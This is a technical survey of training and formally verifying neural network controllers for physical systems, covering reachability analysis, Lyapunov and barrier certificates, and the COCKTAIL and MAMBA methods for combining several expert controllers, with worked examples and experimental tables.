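# Learning safe neural controllers from several experts, with verification during training and physical laws

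## Neural controllers and what it takes to prove one safe

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system like a car, a drone or a spacecraft. It reads the system's state, such as position and speed, and outputs a control input, such as an acceleration command. Engineers have traditionally written control laws by hand or run an optimiser that plans a short way ahead at every step. A trained network can perform better, and Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, note that it also takes less computation during operation than an optimiser.

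The drawback is that nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will behave. A small change in input can cause a large change in output, and in a control system the output affects the next input, so disturbances can build up. A controller that does well in tests may still crash from a state that wasn't tested. Researchers have tried to solve this by training networks on several existing controllers, running a program during training that tries to prove the controller safe, and building the system's physics into the training. These methods all rely on the same few ideas about feedback, sets of states and proof.

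### The closed loop

When a car brakes on a motorway, the controller of the car behind has to keep enough distance. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses this scene as a test problem for verifiers, programs that try to prove a property for every state in a set. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car, six numbers in total. The dynamics are the equations that determine how the state changes. Position changes at the rate of the speed v, and speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a. Acceleration changes at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², which means it follows the command c with a lag and a little air drag. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. It reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed, and outputs the command c for the car behind.

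The controller and the car form a closed loop, because the command changes the state and the state determines the next command. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of this loop. At the start of each control period, the network computes u = κ(x) from the current state x, and the system then evolves under ẋ = f(x, u) with u constant until the next sample. In the car problem, the period is 0.1 seconds. Between samples, the car follows a command computed from a slightly earlier state, and a proof has to cover this motion as well as the samples themselves.

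The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap between the cars is less than 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, this minimum gap is 52 metres. The gap starts anywhere between 79 and 100 metres, with the front car travelling at a little over 32 metres per second and the rear car at a little over 30. The front car then receives the command −2, and the gap must stay above the minimum for five seconds, or 50 control decisions, from every one of these starting states.

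Many tasks also have a goal, such as stopping in a parking space. A reach-avoid property combines the two demands. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write it for a start set I, a goal set G, unsafe sets A(t) and a time limit T:

- Reach: for every x in I there is a time t ≤ T at which the trajectory from x lies in G.
- Avoid: at every time t ≤ T, no trajectory that began in I lies in A(t).

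Small differences between definitions matter when comparing results. Under this definition, trajectories from different starting states may reach the goal at different times, while Jafarpour and colleagues require all trajectories to be in the goal at time T.

### How the network gets its behaviour

In imitation learning, an existing controller acts as the expert. Engineers record states and the control inputs the expert chooses in them, then fit the network to those pairs. The expert may be a hand-designed law, a planning optimiser or another network, and it need not be optimal. Distillation is closely related. *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues) describes it as training a smaller model to mimic a larger one or an ensemble; in control, the smaller model can mimic a combination of controllers. Reinforcement learning uses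 no expert. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens those that lead to a high reward. The designer then has to express safety as a reward, which *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the difficulties of engineering such systems.

None of these methods guarantees safety by itself. Even when an expert is safe and thoroughly understood, a low training error doesn't prove that a controller imitating it is safe. Training measures the error on states that the expert visits, and a slightly wrong action takes the system to a state that the expert would not have visited. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some problems where the expert and the dynamics are smooth and stable, any smooth deterministic imitator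 makes errors in operation that exceed the best achievable training error by a factor exponential in the length of the run. These are worst cases, and a given car may behave far better.

### Reachable sets and why verifiers over-approximate them

The start set of the car problem contains infinitely many states. Simulating a million of them cannot establish that no trajectory from the set ends in a collision, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) stress in *POLAR-Express*. A proof has to treat all the states at once. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can visit from the start set within the time limit. If it contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for that time.

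There is no general way to compute this set exactly, because whether a neural closed loop can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Huang and colleagues derive this from the older result for nonlinear systems without networks. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the controller may be dangerous or the over-approximation may simply be too large. To prove the reach half of a property, the whole over-approximation has to fit inside the goal.

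Most tools work one control period at a time. They compute a set that contains every output the network can give for the current set of states, then propagate the states and outputs through the dynamics to get a "flowpipe", a set that covers all motion during the period. The set at the end of one period becomes the starting set for the next, so any overestimate carries over into later periods.

### Two steps of arithmetic

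A stripped-down version of the car shows how quickly the excess can grow. Let x be the amount by which the gap exceeds its target, in some convenient unit, and let the state after one control period be

x' = x + 0.5u, with the controller u = −x.

The car's excess gap x starts in [1, 2], and states below −0.5 are unsafe. Substituting the controller gives x' = 0.5x, so the gap halves at every step. The true reachable sets are [0.5, 1] after one step and [0.25, 0.5] after two. The controller is safe because x always stays positive.

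Suppose a verifier handles the controller and the dynamics separately. For x in [1, 2], it correctly computes that u lies in [−2, −1]. It then adds the two intervals as if x and u could vary independently. The smallest result is 1 + 0.5·(−2) = 0 and the largest is 2 + 0.5·(−1) = 1.5, which gives the set [0, 1.5]. For the next step, u lies in [−1.5, 0], and the same arithmetic gives [−0.75, 1.5]. This interval includes states below −0.5, so the safety check fails.

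The error arises because the calculation pairs the control −2 with x = 1, although that control occurs only when x = 2. Jafarpour and colleagues say that the method in effect treats the controller as an adversary, free to pick the worst output in its range whatever the state. Each step multiplies the width of the computed interval by 1.5, while the true width halves. After ten steps, the computed interval is about 58 units wide and the true one is less than a thousandth of a unit wide.

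One remedy is to keep the relation between x and u. If the verifier carries forward the expression u = −x instead of the interval [−2, −1], it obtains x' = 0.5x and then 0.25x, and both sets are exact. The remedy also works for real networks, which are not linear. Suppose the verifier can show only that u lies within 0.1 of −x. Then x' lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, which gives [0.45, 1.05], and the second step gives [0.175, 0.575]. The added error never exceeds 0.1 over any number of steps, as long as the same band holds, because the analysis now includes the controller's effect of halving earlier errors at each step.

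The other remedy is to split the start set. If we treat [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] as separate problems, even the crude interval method gives [−0.25, 0.875] and [−0.125, 1] after two steps. Neither piece reaches the unsafe region, which proves the controller safe for this horizon.

| Set of possible states | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True set | [1, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 0.5] |
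| x and u as independent intervals | [1, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| Independent intervals, start set in two pieces | [1, 2] | [0.25, 1.25] | [−0.25, 1] |
| Relation u = −x kept | [1, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 0.5] |

Splitting can require too many pieces. The interval method needs 58 pieces to pass the same check after ten steps. A system with six state variables that needed pieces this fine along every axis would require 58⁶, or about 38 billion. Practical verifiers combine both remedies.

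Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that early tools which joined a network analyser to a separate analyser for the dynamics had the same compounding errors as the toy problem. A related loss of precision, the "wrapping effect", arises whenever a tool encloses a tilted or curved set in a box and then has to include the box's empty corners in later calculations. In a worked case in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), most of the excess came from over-approximating the network, and comparatively little from the dynamics.

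### The verifier's tools

Bound propagation is the standard way to keep a linear relation through a network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains it in detail. Layers that multiply by weights and add constants are already linear and cause no error. The error comes from activation functions such as the ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the input z of a ReLU ranges over [−1, 2], its output lies below the straight line ⅔(z + 1) and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. The verifier replaces every activation with such a pair of lines and works backwards from the output, choosing the upper or the lower line according to the sign of each coefficient. The result is a linear function of the network's input that bounds the output on the whole input box, and its minimum on the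 box is easy to find. The procedure takes about as much computation as one gradient in training. It also applies to functions other than networks, such as one that combines controller and dynamics in a single expression.

Branch and bound makes splitting systematic. The verifier first computes a bound on the full set. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier cuts the set in two and repeats the process on each half. Linear bounds fit better on smaller pieces, so the verifier soon proves the property on most of them. A simple rule for choosing cuts halves the longest side of the box, and a better one also accounts for how strongly the bound depends on each side. Graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. A separate search looks for counterexamples at the same time, so a run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out. A verifier can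 also branch on a neuron, treating negative and positive inputs to it as separate cases. Akinwande and colleagues extend branch and bound to the closed loop unrolled over all its time steps, cutting on both intermediate states and neurons. They still call scale the central obstacle, because existing verifiers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

Polynomials can follow curved relations, which straight lines cannot. Huang and colleagues look for a polynomial P and an error ε such that the network's output κ(x) lies within ε of P(x) for every x in the current set. They use Bernstein polynomials, which can be computed from the function's values on a regular grid alone. On [0, 1] with degree d, the polynomial is the sum over k from 0 to d of κ(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. With a high enough degree,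 it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The error bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change of output per unit change of input. If that constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, so finitely many samples bound the output everywhere between them. This is why a network with a small Lipschitz constant is easier to verify.

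A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a remainder interval guaranteed to contain the difference between the polynomial and the true function. Verifiers had long used Taylor models for the dynamics, and Wang and colleagues also propagate them through the network, layer by layer. The polynomial's variables stand for the initial state and the time, so the result preserves how later states depend on the initial state. The interval calculation above loses this dependence. Polynomials in many variables require a lot of computation, so methods that track only the ranges of values remain attractive for simple problems.

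### Certificates and proofs for all time

Step-by-step analysis covers only a finite number of steps. Even a careful over-approximation accumulates error with each step, which *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing controller, gives as the reason such tools cannot provide guarantees over unbounded time. Safety over unbounded time can be proved with an invariant set, which is a set the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is always safe. In the toy problem, [0, 2] is such a set because halving any number in it gives another number in it, so checking one step is enough to cover every later step.

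Finding such sets is hard, and certificates help. A certificate is a function of the state whose properties imply stability or safety. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the main kinds. The oldest is the Lyapunov function V, which resembles an energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, so the system must approach the target. In discrete time, Li and colleagues require V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0 (κ is now a decay rate, not the network). For the toy car, V(x) = x² works, since V(0.5x) = 0.25x². Every set of the form "V at most c" is then invariant, because V cannot increase.

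A barrier function is used to prove safety directly. In the convention of Dawson and colleagues, h is at most zero on the safe invariant set and positive on the unsafe states, and the dynamics must never carry h from below zero to above it. The toy car shows why one may want a barrier function in addition to a Lyapunov function. The smallest set of the form x² ≤ c that contains the start set [1, 2] is [−2, 2], which includes unsafe states, so x² proves convergence but not safety. The function h(x) = −x proves safety because h(x') = 0.5h(x), so h stays at or below zero once it is there, and x never becomes negative. This proof holds for all time, whereas the interval method could not prove safety for two steps.

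The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but a Lyapunov function V can identify a part of it that is guaranteed. Li and colleagues choose a box around the target and a level ρ, and the verifier checks that every state in the box with V(x) < ρ has a successor that is still in the box and has a sufficiently lower V. If so, all of these states belong to the region of attraction. The check covers a single step, so no error accumulates over time. In continuous time, the decrease condition becomes too tight to verify right at the target, so the proof usually leaves out a small neighbourhood around it and shows that trajectories enter that neighbourhood and stay there.

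For complicated dynamics, people now train a second network to serve as V or h. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, and Manganaris and colleagues caution that the trained network may violate them elsewhere, or that the chosen type of network may be unable to represent a valid certificate. A verifier therefore has to check a learned certificate before it counts as proof.

### Four strengths of claim

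Papers on safe neural control use the word "safe" for claims of very different weight.

The weakest evidence that a controller is safe is a success rate in simulation, such as no collisions in 1,000 runs, because it covers only those runs. A deliberate search for failures is more informative than random runs, but it can't prove that none exist either.

A bound that holds with a stated probability is stronger evidence. If the 1,000 runs began from states drawn independently at random and none failed, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.3%. Bensalem and colleagues favour statistical guarantees of this kind because they doubt that formal proof will scale to large networks. They measure the chance of failure on a random demand, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs in use. The bound is only as accurate as those weights, and a controller that fails every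 time on one rare kind of road may still pass comfortably.

A proof for a finite time holds with certainty for every starting state in the given set, but only up to the time horizon. For the car, that horizon is five seconds after the front car brakes.

A proof for all time has no time horizon, and normally uses an invariant set or a certificate. It is formally the strongest of the four, but not always the most useful. An all-time proof for a tiny set of starting states may be less useful to an engineer than a ten-second proof for all the states that occur on the road.

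Each of these proofs holds only for a model of the dynamics. The theorem about the car assumes a drag coefficient of 0.0001 and a lead car that receives the command −2, so it does not cover a wet road, worn brakes or a lead driver who brakes harder. Manganaris and colleagues see the reliance on highly accurate, deterministic models as a basic limit of reachability tools, which have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems. Adding a disturbance of bounded size to the model at every step extends the proof to every disturbance within the bound, but it also enlarges the reachable sets, so a property that was provable may no longer be. Probabilistic bounds from simulation depend on the simulator in the same way.

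### Three approaches and the difficulty each addresses

An engineer often has a few imperfect controllers, or experts, and no good one. Each may work well in one part of the state space and poorly in another. Zhu and colleagues describe systems in which a separate component switches among several controllers, and note that these systems need new methods of safety analysis. Training one network on all the experts is meant to combine their strengths and leave only one controller to analyse.

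A network trained only for performance can be impossible to prove safe, even if it is safe, because the sets the verifier computes can become too large, as they do for u = −x under interval arithmetic. Verification in the loop uses the verifier's results during training to push the network towards behaviour that is both safe and provable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points to a group of methods with this aim.

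Training samples cover finitely many states, whereas the equations of motion apply to every state the model describes. Physics-informed learning puts the known equations into the loss, the network or the control law, which supplies information about states that no sample covers. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, observe that models trained on data alone often lack guarantees of physical consistency and of sound behaviour beyond the data.

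## COCKTAIL: mixing several experts and distilling them into one network

In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) set out to build one good neural controller from several mediocre experts, which can be hand-designed control laws or neural networks. Their method, COCKTAIL, first uses reinforcement learning to learn how to weight the experts' outputs in each state, then trains a single network to reproduce the weighted result. This network should stay safe even when its measurements are disturbed, use little control effort, and be easy to verify, as measured by the verifier's computing time. That last aim made COCKTAIL the starting point for multi-expert methods that treat ease of verification as a training goal.

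### Two forerunners

The oldest way to combine controllers is to switch between them. In the 1990s Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs until a monitor switches to a trusted fallback. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended switching to several neural controllers. They computed an invariant set for each controller inside the safe region. A state in one controller's set stays there as long as that controller acts, so at least one controller is a safe choice at every later step. A learned policy picks among the controllers to save energy, and a guard overrides any unsafe pick. If the system starts in the union of the invariant sets, it provably stays safe for all time. In 500 simulated runs of an oscillator started in that union, switching was always safe, while the two controllers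 alone were safe in 86.4% and 95.6% of runs.

The other forerunner, *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019), used a single expert. It retrained an existing network into a copy with a smaller Lipschitz constant. Each training step computes two gradients, one to reduce the copying error and one to reduce the constant. If the two roughly agree, the update goes midway between them. If they conflict, the update follows one gradient after removing the part that would work against the other aim.

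They tested this on a simulated car that has to drive around an obstacle and reach a target in 40 control steps. The original network had a Lipschitz constant of 244.3. The verifier ReachNN ran on it for 13 hours and stopped at step 15, when its over-approximation of the reachable states touched the obstacle. For a distilled copy with a constant of 13.1, ReachNN proved the whole reach-avoid property in 78 minutes. Both networks reached the target in simulation, so the benefit of the copy was that it could be verified. However, it turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle. Fan, Huang and colleagues later added this kind of distillation to the verifier ReachNN* as an option.

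### Mixing the experts

COCKTAIL replaces switching with a weighted sum. If κ₁, …, κₙ are the experts and s is the state, the control input is

u = clip(a₁(s)·κ₁(s) + … + aₙ(s)·κₙ(s)).

A neural network takes s as input and outputs the weights a₁, …, aₙ, and the clip function limits the weighted sum to the actuator's range. Each weight can be anywhere from −A to A, for some bound A of at least 1, so weights can be negative. They do not have to add up to 1.

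Suppose that in some state expert 1 outputs 2, expert 2 outputs 3, the actuator accepts anything from −20 to 20, and A is 2. Switching can apply either 2 or 3, and averaging, with positive weights that add up to 1, can apply anything between them. If the state requires an input of 8, neither method can produce it, but a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 2 gives 2 + 6 = 8. Both experts' outputs may even have the wrong sign. Weights of 1 and −2 then give 2 − 6 = −4, which no average of two positive numbers can produce. In this state the weighted sum can take any value from −10 to 10.

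The weights have so much freedom that the experts hardly restrict the result. Wang and colleagues tested COCKTAIL on three systems, each with a single control input, so the weight network can choose almost any input unless all the experts' outputs are near zero. This makes it close to a new controller that uses the experts' outputs as a scale. The experts matter more when there are several inputs, because each expert gets one weight for all of them. With two experts and three actuators, for instance, the combined input must lie in a plane. The experiments include no controller trained from scratch with the same algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the experts and how much from another round of reinforcement learning.

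The weight network is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of simulated steps, PPO makes choices that did better than expected more likely, with a penalty on large changes to the policy. The reward is a large negative number if the state leaves the safe region. Otherwise it depends only on control effort and falls as effort grows. COCKTAIL therefore does not need to identify the best expert in each state, unlike MAMBA, a 2020 method that estimates which expert is best and imitates it.

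### Distilling the mixture

The mixed controller contains all the experts plus the weight network. It takes up a lot of storage, and Wang and colleagues could not verify it with the tools of the time. They therefore trained one small network, the student, to reproduce the mixed controller's outputs.

Plain distillation would minimise the squared difference between the student's output and the mixture's output u in the same state. COCKTAIL's "robust distillation" changes this in two ways. With a fixed probability p, it shifts the student's input by a perturbation δ while leaving the target u as it was. It also adds a penalty on the size of the student's weights, written q:

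loss = (κ*(s + δ; q) − u)² + λ‖q‖².

The perturbation comes from the fast gradient sign method, a simple way to construct an adversarial attack. The method computes how the student's error changes with each state variable, then moves every variable by a fixed amount Δ in the direction that increases the error. For a state of (1.0, −0.5) with Δ = 0.3, the shifted state might be (1.3, −0.8). The student has to give nearly the same output in both states, so its output must change slowly between them.

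The weight penalty acts on the Lipschitz constant more directly. Wang and colleagues bound the constant by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices, with an extra factor of ¼ for each sigmoid layer. If training shrinks each norm in a three-layer network by 20%, the bound falls by almost half, since 0.8³ = 0.51. The true constant may be much lower than the bound.

### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant saves verification time

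The verifier in the COCKTAIL experiments uses the technique of ReachNN, which replaces the student with a Bernstein polynomial plus an error band. Fan and colleagues give the formula for the band. If a box of states has sides w₁, …, wₘ and a grid of sample points cuts side j into pⱼ pieces, the error is at most

L·√((w₁/p₁)² + … + (wₘ/pₘ)²) + the largest error at a grid point,

where L is the Lipschitz constant. The first term is proportional to L, so a steeper network needs a finer grid. Take a square of states with side 4 and suppose that the first term may be at most 0.1. A network with L = 7.6 needs 430 pieces per side, or about 185,000 grid cells. A network with L = 20.5 needs 1,160 per side, or about 1.35 million cells. The second network is 2.7 times steeper and takes about seven times as many samples. With four state variables it would take about 53 times as many.

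A verifier that uses a coarse grid must accept a wide error band, which makes the rest of the proof harder because the analysis treats the band as an additional disturbance that may push the system at every step. An optimiser then looks for a polynomial v such that the states with v(s) ≤ 0 form an invariant set despite all disturbances. In the oscillator study of Wang, Huang and Zhu, a polynomial of degree 3 left an error of 0.27 on a control range of −1 to 1, and the optimiser returned an empty set. Raising the degree to 7 reduced the error only to 0.163, and the computation took 41 hours. Splitting the region into three parts, each with its own polynomial of degree 3, reduced the error to 0.102 in about two hours and yielded a much larger invariant set.

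How much a small constant helps depends on the verifier. Fan and colleagues found that Verisig lost precision quickly when the constant was large, even though it never uses the constant explicitly. Sherlock, a third tool, finds its error bound by solving an optimisation problem over the exact network, and it needed six seconds whether the constant was 8.3, 50 or 93.6. Today's leading verifiers use the bound propagation and branch and bound that Li and colleagues describe. These methods work with slopes on small pieces of the state space and do not need one constant for the entire network. COCKTAIL's timings therefore apply to one family of tools. The constant is also only a proxy for the verifier's result, whereas Design-while-verify, a later method, trains directly on the verifier's reachable sets.

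### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested COCKTAIL on three simulated systems, each with two experts.

The Van der Pol oscillator has two state variables, which follow

s₁' = s₁ + 0.05·s₂,
s₂' = s₂ + 0.05·[(1 − s₁²)·s₂ − s₁ + u] + ω,

where ω is a random disturbance of at most 0.05. Both variables have to stay between −2 and 2, and runs may start anywhere in that square. The experts are two networks trained by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another reinforcement learning algorithm, with different settings.

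The second system is abstract and has three variables: ẋ = y + 0.5z², ẏ = z and ż = u. x, y and z must all stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and runs may start anywhere in that cube. One expert is a DDPG network and the other is a polynomial control law from earlier work.

The third is the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right. The pole may tilt by at most 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees), and the cart may move at most 2.4 units from the centre. Both experts are DDPG networks.

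For each system, the team drew 500 random starting states and simulated every controller from them. The safe control rate is the share of starts from which the state never leaves the safe region. Energy is the sum of the absolute control inputs over 100 steps (200 for the cartpole), averaged over the safe starts only.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Switching | Mixture | Plain student | Robust student |
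|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oscillator:** safe control rate (%) | 85 | 79.4 | 88.4 | 98 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 94.1 | 97.9 | 94.2 | 96.3 | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| Lipschitz constant | 35.4 | 15.1 | – | – | 20.5 | 7.6 |
| **3D system:** safe control rate (%) | 91 | 88.6 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 99 |
| Energy | 16.6 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Lipschitz constant | 251 | 0.72 | – | – | 12.1 | 7.1 |
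| **Cartpole:** safe control rate (%) | 81.6 | 84 | 90.4 | 99 | 99 | 98.6 |
| Energy | 106.1 | 74.7 | 84.8 | 28.8 | 29 | 27.7 |
| Lipschitz constant | 359.7 | 303.9 | – | – | 126.1 | 72.5 |

Nearly all of the gain in safety comes from mixing. On the oscillator, the mixture fails from 10 of the 500 starting states, while switching fails from 58. Distillation then changes the number of failures by a few in either direction, which may well be chance. Robust distillation does lower the Lipschitz constant, to 40 to 60% below that of the plain student, and it saves a little energy.

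The difference between the two students was larger when the team shifted the measured state by 10 to 15% of its range, either at random or with the gradient sign attack.

| | Plain student, attack | Robust student, attack | Plain student, noise | Robust student, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oscillator:** safe control rate (%) | 95.2 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 837.3 | 132.1 | 383.8 | 98.9 |
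| **3D system:** safe control rate (%) | 91.6 | 98.2 | 96 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 149.2 | 25.7 | 61.3 | 15.5 |
| **Cartpole:** safe control rate (%) | 92.2 | 96 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| Energy | 30.6 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 28.1 |

On the oscillator, the plain student still keeps most runs safe under attack, but it uses almost nine times its normal energy because its output changes sharply whenever the measurement shifts. The robust student uses about one and a half times its normal energy. Robust distillation trains against the same kind of attack that the test uses, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

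The formal results cover two of the systems. For the oscillator, the verifier computed an invariant set for the robust student in about 32 minutes. For the plain student, it needed around 11 hours and higher-degree polynomials, yet the set it found was more conservative. For the 3D system, the team computed the reachable set of the robust student over 15 control steps and proved it safe within minutes. The same computation for the plain student crashed with a memory error after 12 steps.

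### How far the results reach

Wang and colleagues state a proposition that COCKTAIL can learn an optimal mixing policy, which performs at least as well as any single expert and any switching policy. The performance guarantee follows easily from optimality, because giving one expert a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 reproduces switching. The claim that COCKTAIL can learn the optimal policy rests on an earlier theorem that PPO with neural networks converges to the global optimum. That theorem describes the limit of training, which a real run does not reach.

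Even an optimal policy is optimal only for the reward, which trades safety against energy use. The oscillator's mixture is much safer than its first expert but uses slightly more energy (96.3 against 94.1). The proposition also applies only to the mixture, not to the student network that would control the system.

The safe control rates are estimates from simulation. For the cartpole, seven failures in 500 runs put the true failure probability between about 0.6 and 2.9%, with 95% confidence. Some failures would happen with any controller. If the oscillator starts at s₁ = 1.95 and s₂ = 1.5, for example, then at the next step s₁ is 1.95 + 0.05·1.5 = 2.025, which is outside the square, before the input can affect it. Starts like this make up 1.25% of the square, so no controller can have a true safe control rate above 98.75%. COCKTAIL's robust student failed from six of 500 starts, which is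 about as few as any controller could.

The same kind of check raises a problem with the 3D system. Suppose a run starts at x = 0.45 and y = 0.4. While the state is inside the cube, z is at least −0.5, so y falls by at most 0.5 per second. After half a second x is above 0.58, outside the cube, whatever the controller does. Starts that are lost for this reason, including those on the opposite side, make up at least 5.9% of the cube's volume. No controller could then keep more than about 94% of the starts safe, yet the table lists 96.8% for switching and 99% for the robust student. The simulations must have differed from the published description, perhaps by using a smaller start set or a larger safe region. The percentages therefore cannot be relied on, though the ranking of the methods may still be right.

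The comparison with switching also depends on where the system starts. The guarantee of Wang, Huang and Zhu covers starts in the union of the experts' invariant sets, and their method never failed in their own tests from that union. The 88.4% figure in the COCKTAIL experiments comes from starts all over the square, many of which the guarantee does not cover. An engineer who can choose where the system starts may prefer a smaller region with a proof to a larger one with a good success rate.

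COCKTAIL proves that the oscillator stays safe for all time from any start in its invariant set, for every disturbance ω within its bound. This proof assumes exact measurements. Wang and colleagues explain that the over-approximation error becomes too large when they add attacks or noise, so they could only simulate those cases. The proof for the 3D system covers only a starting box of 0.005 by 0.005 by 0.01, about one four-millionth of the cube's volume, and only 15 steps, or three quarters of a second. The cartpole, which has the most state variables and the steepest student, has no formal result.

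### Later methods that combine controllers with guarantees

A mixture of two safe controllers can be unsafe. If one expert steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the system straight into it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, name such cancellation as one reason blended controllers are hard to certify. Another is that a blend can come to rest at a point where neither controller would have stopped. COCKTAIL learns the blend first and analyses the distilled network afterwards. Most recent work instead keeps the separate controllers running and proves properties of how they are combined.

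One option is to restrict the blend. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a study with an F-16 test jet, blends the commands of a human or AI pilot with those of a backup controller. The weight depends on how far the aircraft is from the edge of a set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. At the edge the backup has full control, and the safety theorem relies on this. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) examines the same type of blend, which takes less computation than solving an optimisation problem at every step. In its example the blend is provably safe but causes unwanted oscillations that the optimisation-based controller avoids.

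Other researchers also work with unions of safe sets. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which switching between controllers, each with its own barrier function, keeps the system inside the union of their safe sets. *SafeSpace* (2026) uses a single continuous controller for the whole union, without switching or blending, provided the barrier functions satisfy a compatibility condition.

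Jäger and colleagues return to the Simplex architecture and give it several fallback controllers. They test it on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Before deployment, they use reachable sets to prove which states each fallback can recover from, separately for each range of path curvature. During operation, a network trained by imitation drives the robot. A monitor predicts the state each command would lead to, and accepts the command only if at least one fallback is proved to recover from that state for the curvature ahead. The check takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Predicting one step ahead is enough in the mathematical model. For the physical robot, the team used a more realistic simulator to determine how far ahead the monitor must predict.

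*SAC-MoE* (2025) gives learning more freedom than COCKTAIL does. It also uses real-valued weights, but it trains the experts and the weights together. This lets the experts specialise for different operating conditions, but it also means that nobody can certify them in advance.

The closest of these methods to COCKTAIL's original setting also gives reinforcement learning a choice of existing controllers. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, assemble 81 feedback laws for a quadcopter that all share one Lyapunov function. The error state z has 14 components, and under law i it changes at the rate Aᵢz, apart from a bounded term that comes from the reference path. The designers look for a single matrix P such that V(z) = zᵀPz decreases under all 81 laws, which for a fixed positive definite matrix Q means

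AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for every i.

If V is small enough at the start, the state stays within the permitted tracking errors however often the policy switches, even while it is choosing at random during training. The condition is linear in Aᵢ, so it would also hold for any weighted average of the laws, even if the weights vary from state to state. It might not hold for COCKTAIL's weights, which can be negative or add up to more than 1.

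In simulation, the learned policy had an 18% smaller hovering error than one fixed law from the middle of the library. Tsai and colleagues also trained a policy on a second library with more widely spread settings. Each of its 81 laws is stable on its own, but the search found no quadratic Lyapunov function that they share. Under ideal conditions, this policy also completed every run safely. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, the policy trained on the certified library was still safe in every run, while the other was safe in only 2% of them. At 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. The proof assumes an exact model without delays, so it does not explain the difference at 60 milliseconds.

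## MAMBA: imitating whichever expert is best in each state

Unlike COCKTAIL, MAMBA (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020, *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*) starts by training one network per expert to predict how much reward that expert would earn from a given state. It then trains a new controller, the learner, to do better than the highest of these predictions. The method needs a reward signal and a way to hand control to an expert in the middle of a run. It can be used without knowing how the experts work or even recording their actions.

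### The best value in each state

Suppose each run lasts T steps. Expert k's value function V_k(s) is the average total reward the expert earns if it controls the system from state s until the end of the run.

Imitating only the expert with the highest average reward can waste most of what the experts know. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a branching maze where one expert always goes left and the other always goes right. Each earns ½, but switching between them once earns ¾, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

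MAMBA therefore compares the experts separately in each state, using the baseline

f(s) = max over k of V_k(s).

In each state s, the greedy policy looks one step ahead and takes the action a with the largest r(s, a) + E[f(s')], where r is the immediate reward, s' is the next state and E averages over the possible next states. Suppose that in some state expert 1 has a value of 10 and expert 2 a value of 8. Expert 1's action earns 1 and leads to a state where expert 1 would earn 9 more but expert 2 would earn 12, so taking that action and then switching to expert 2 is worth 13. If a third action, which neither expert would choose, earns 3 and leads to a state with f = 11, the greedy policy takes it because its total is 14.

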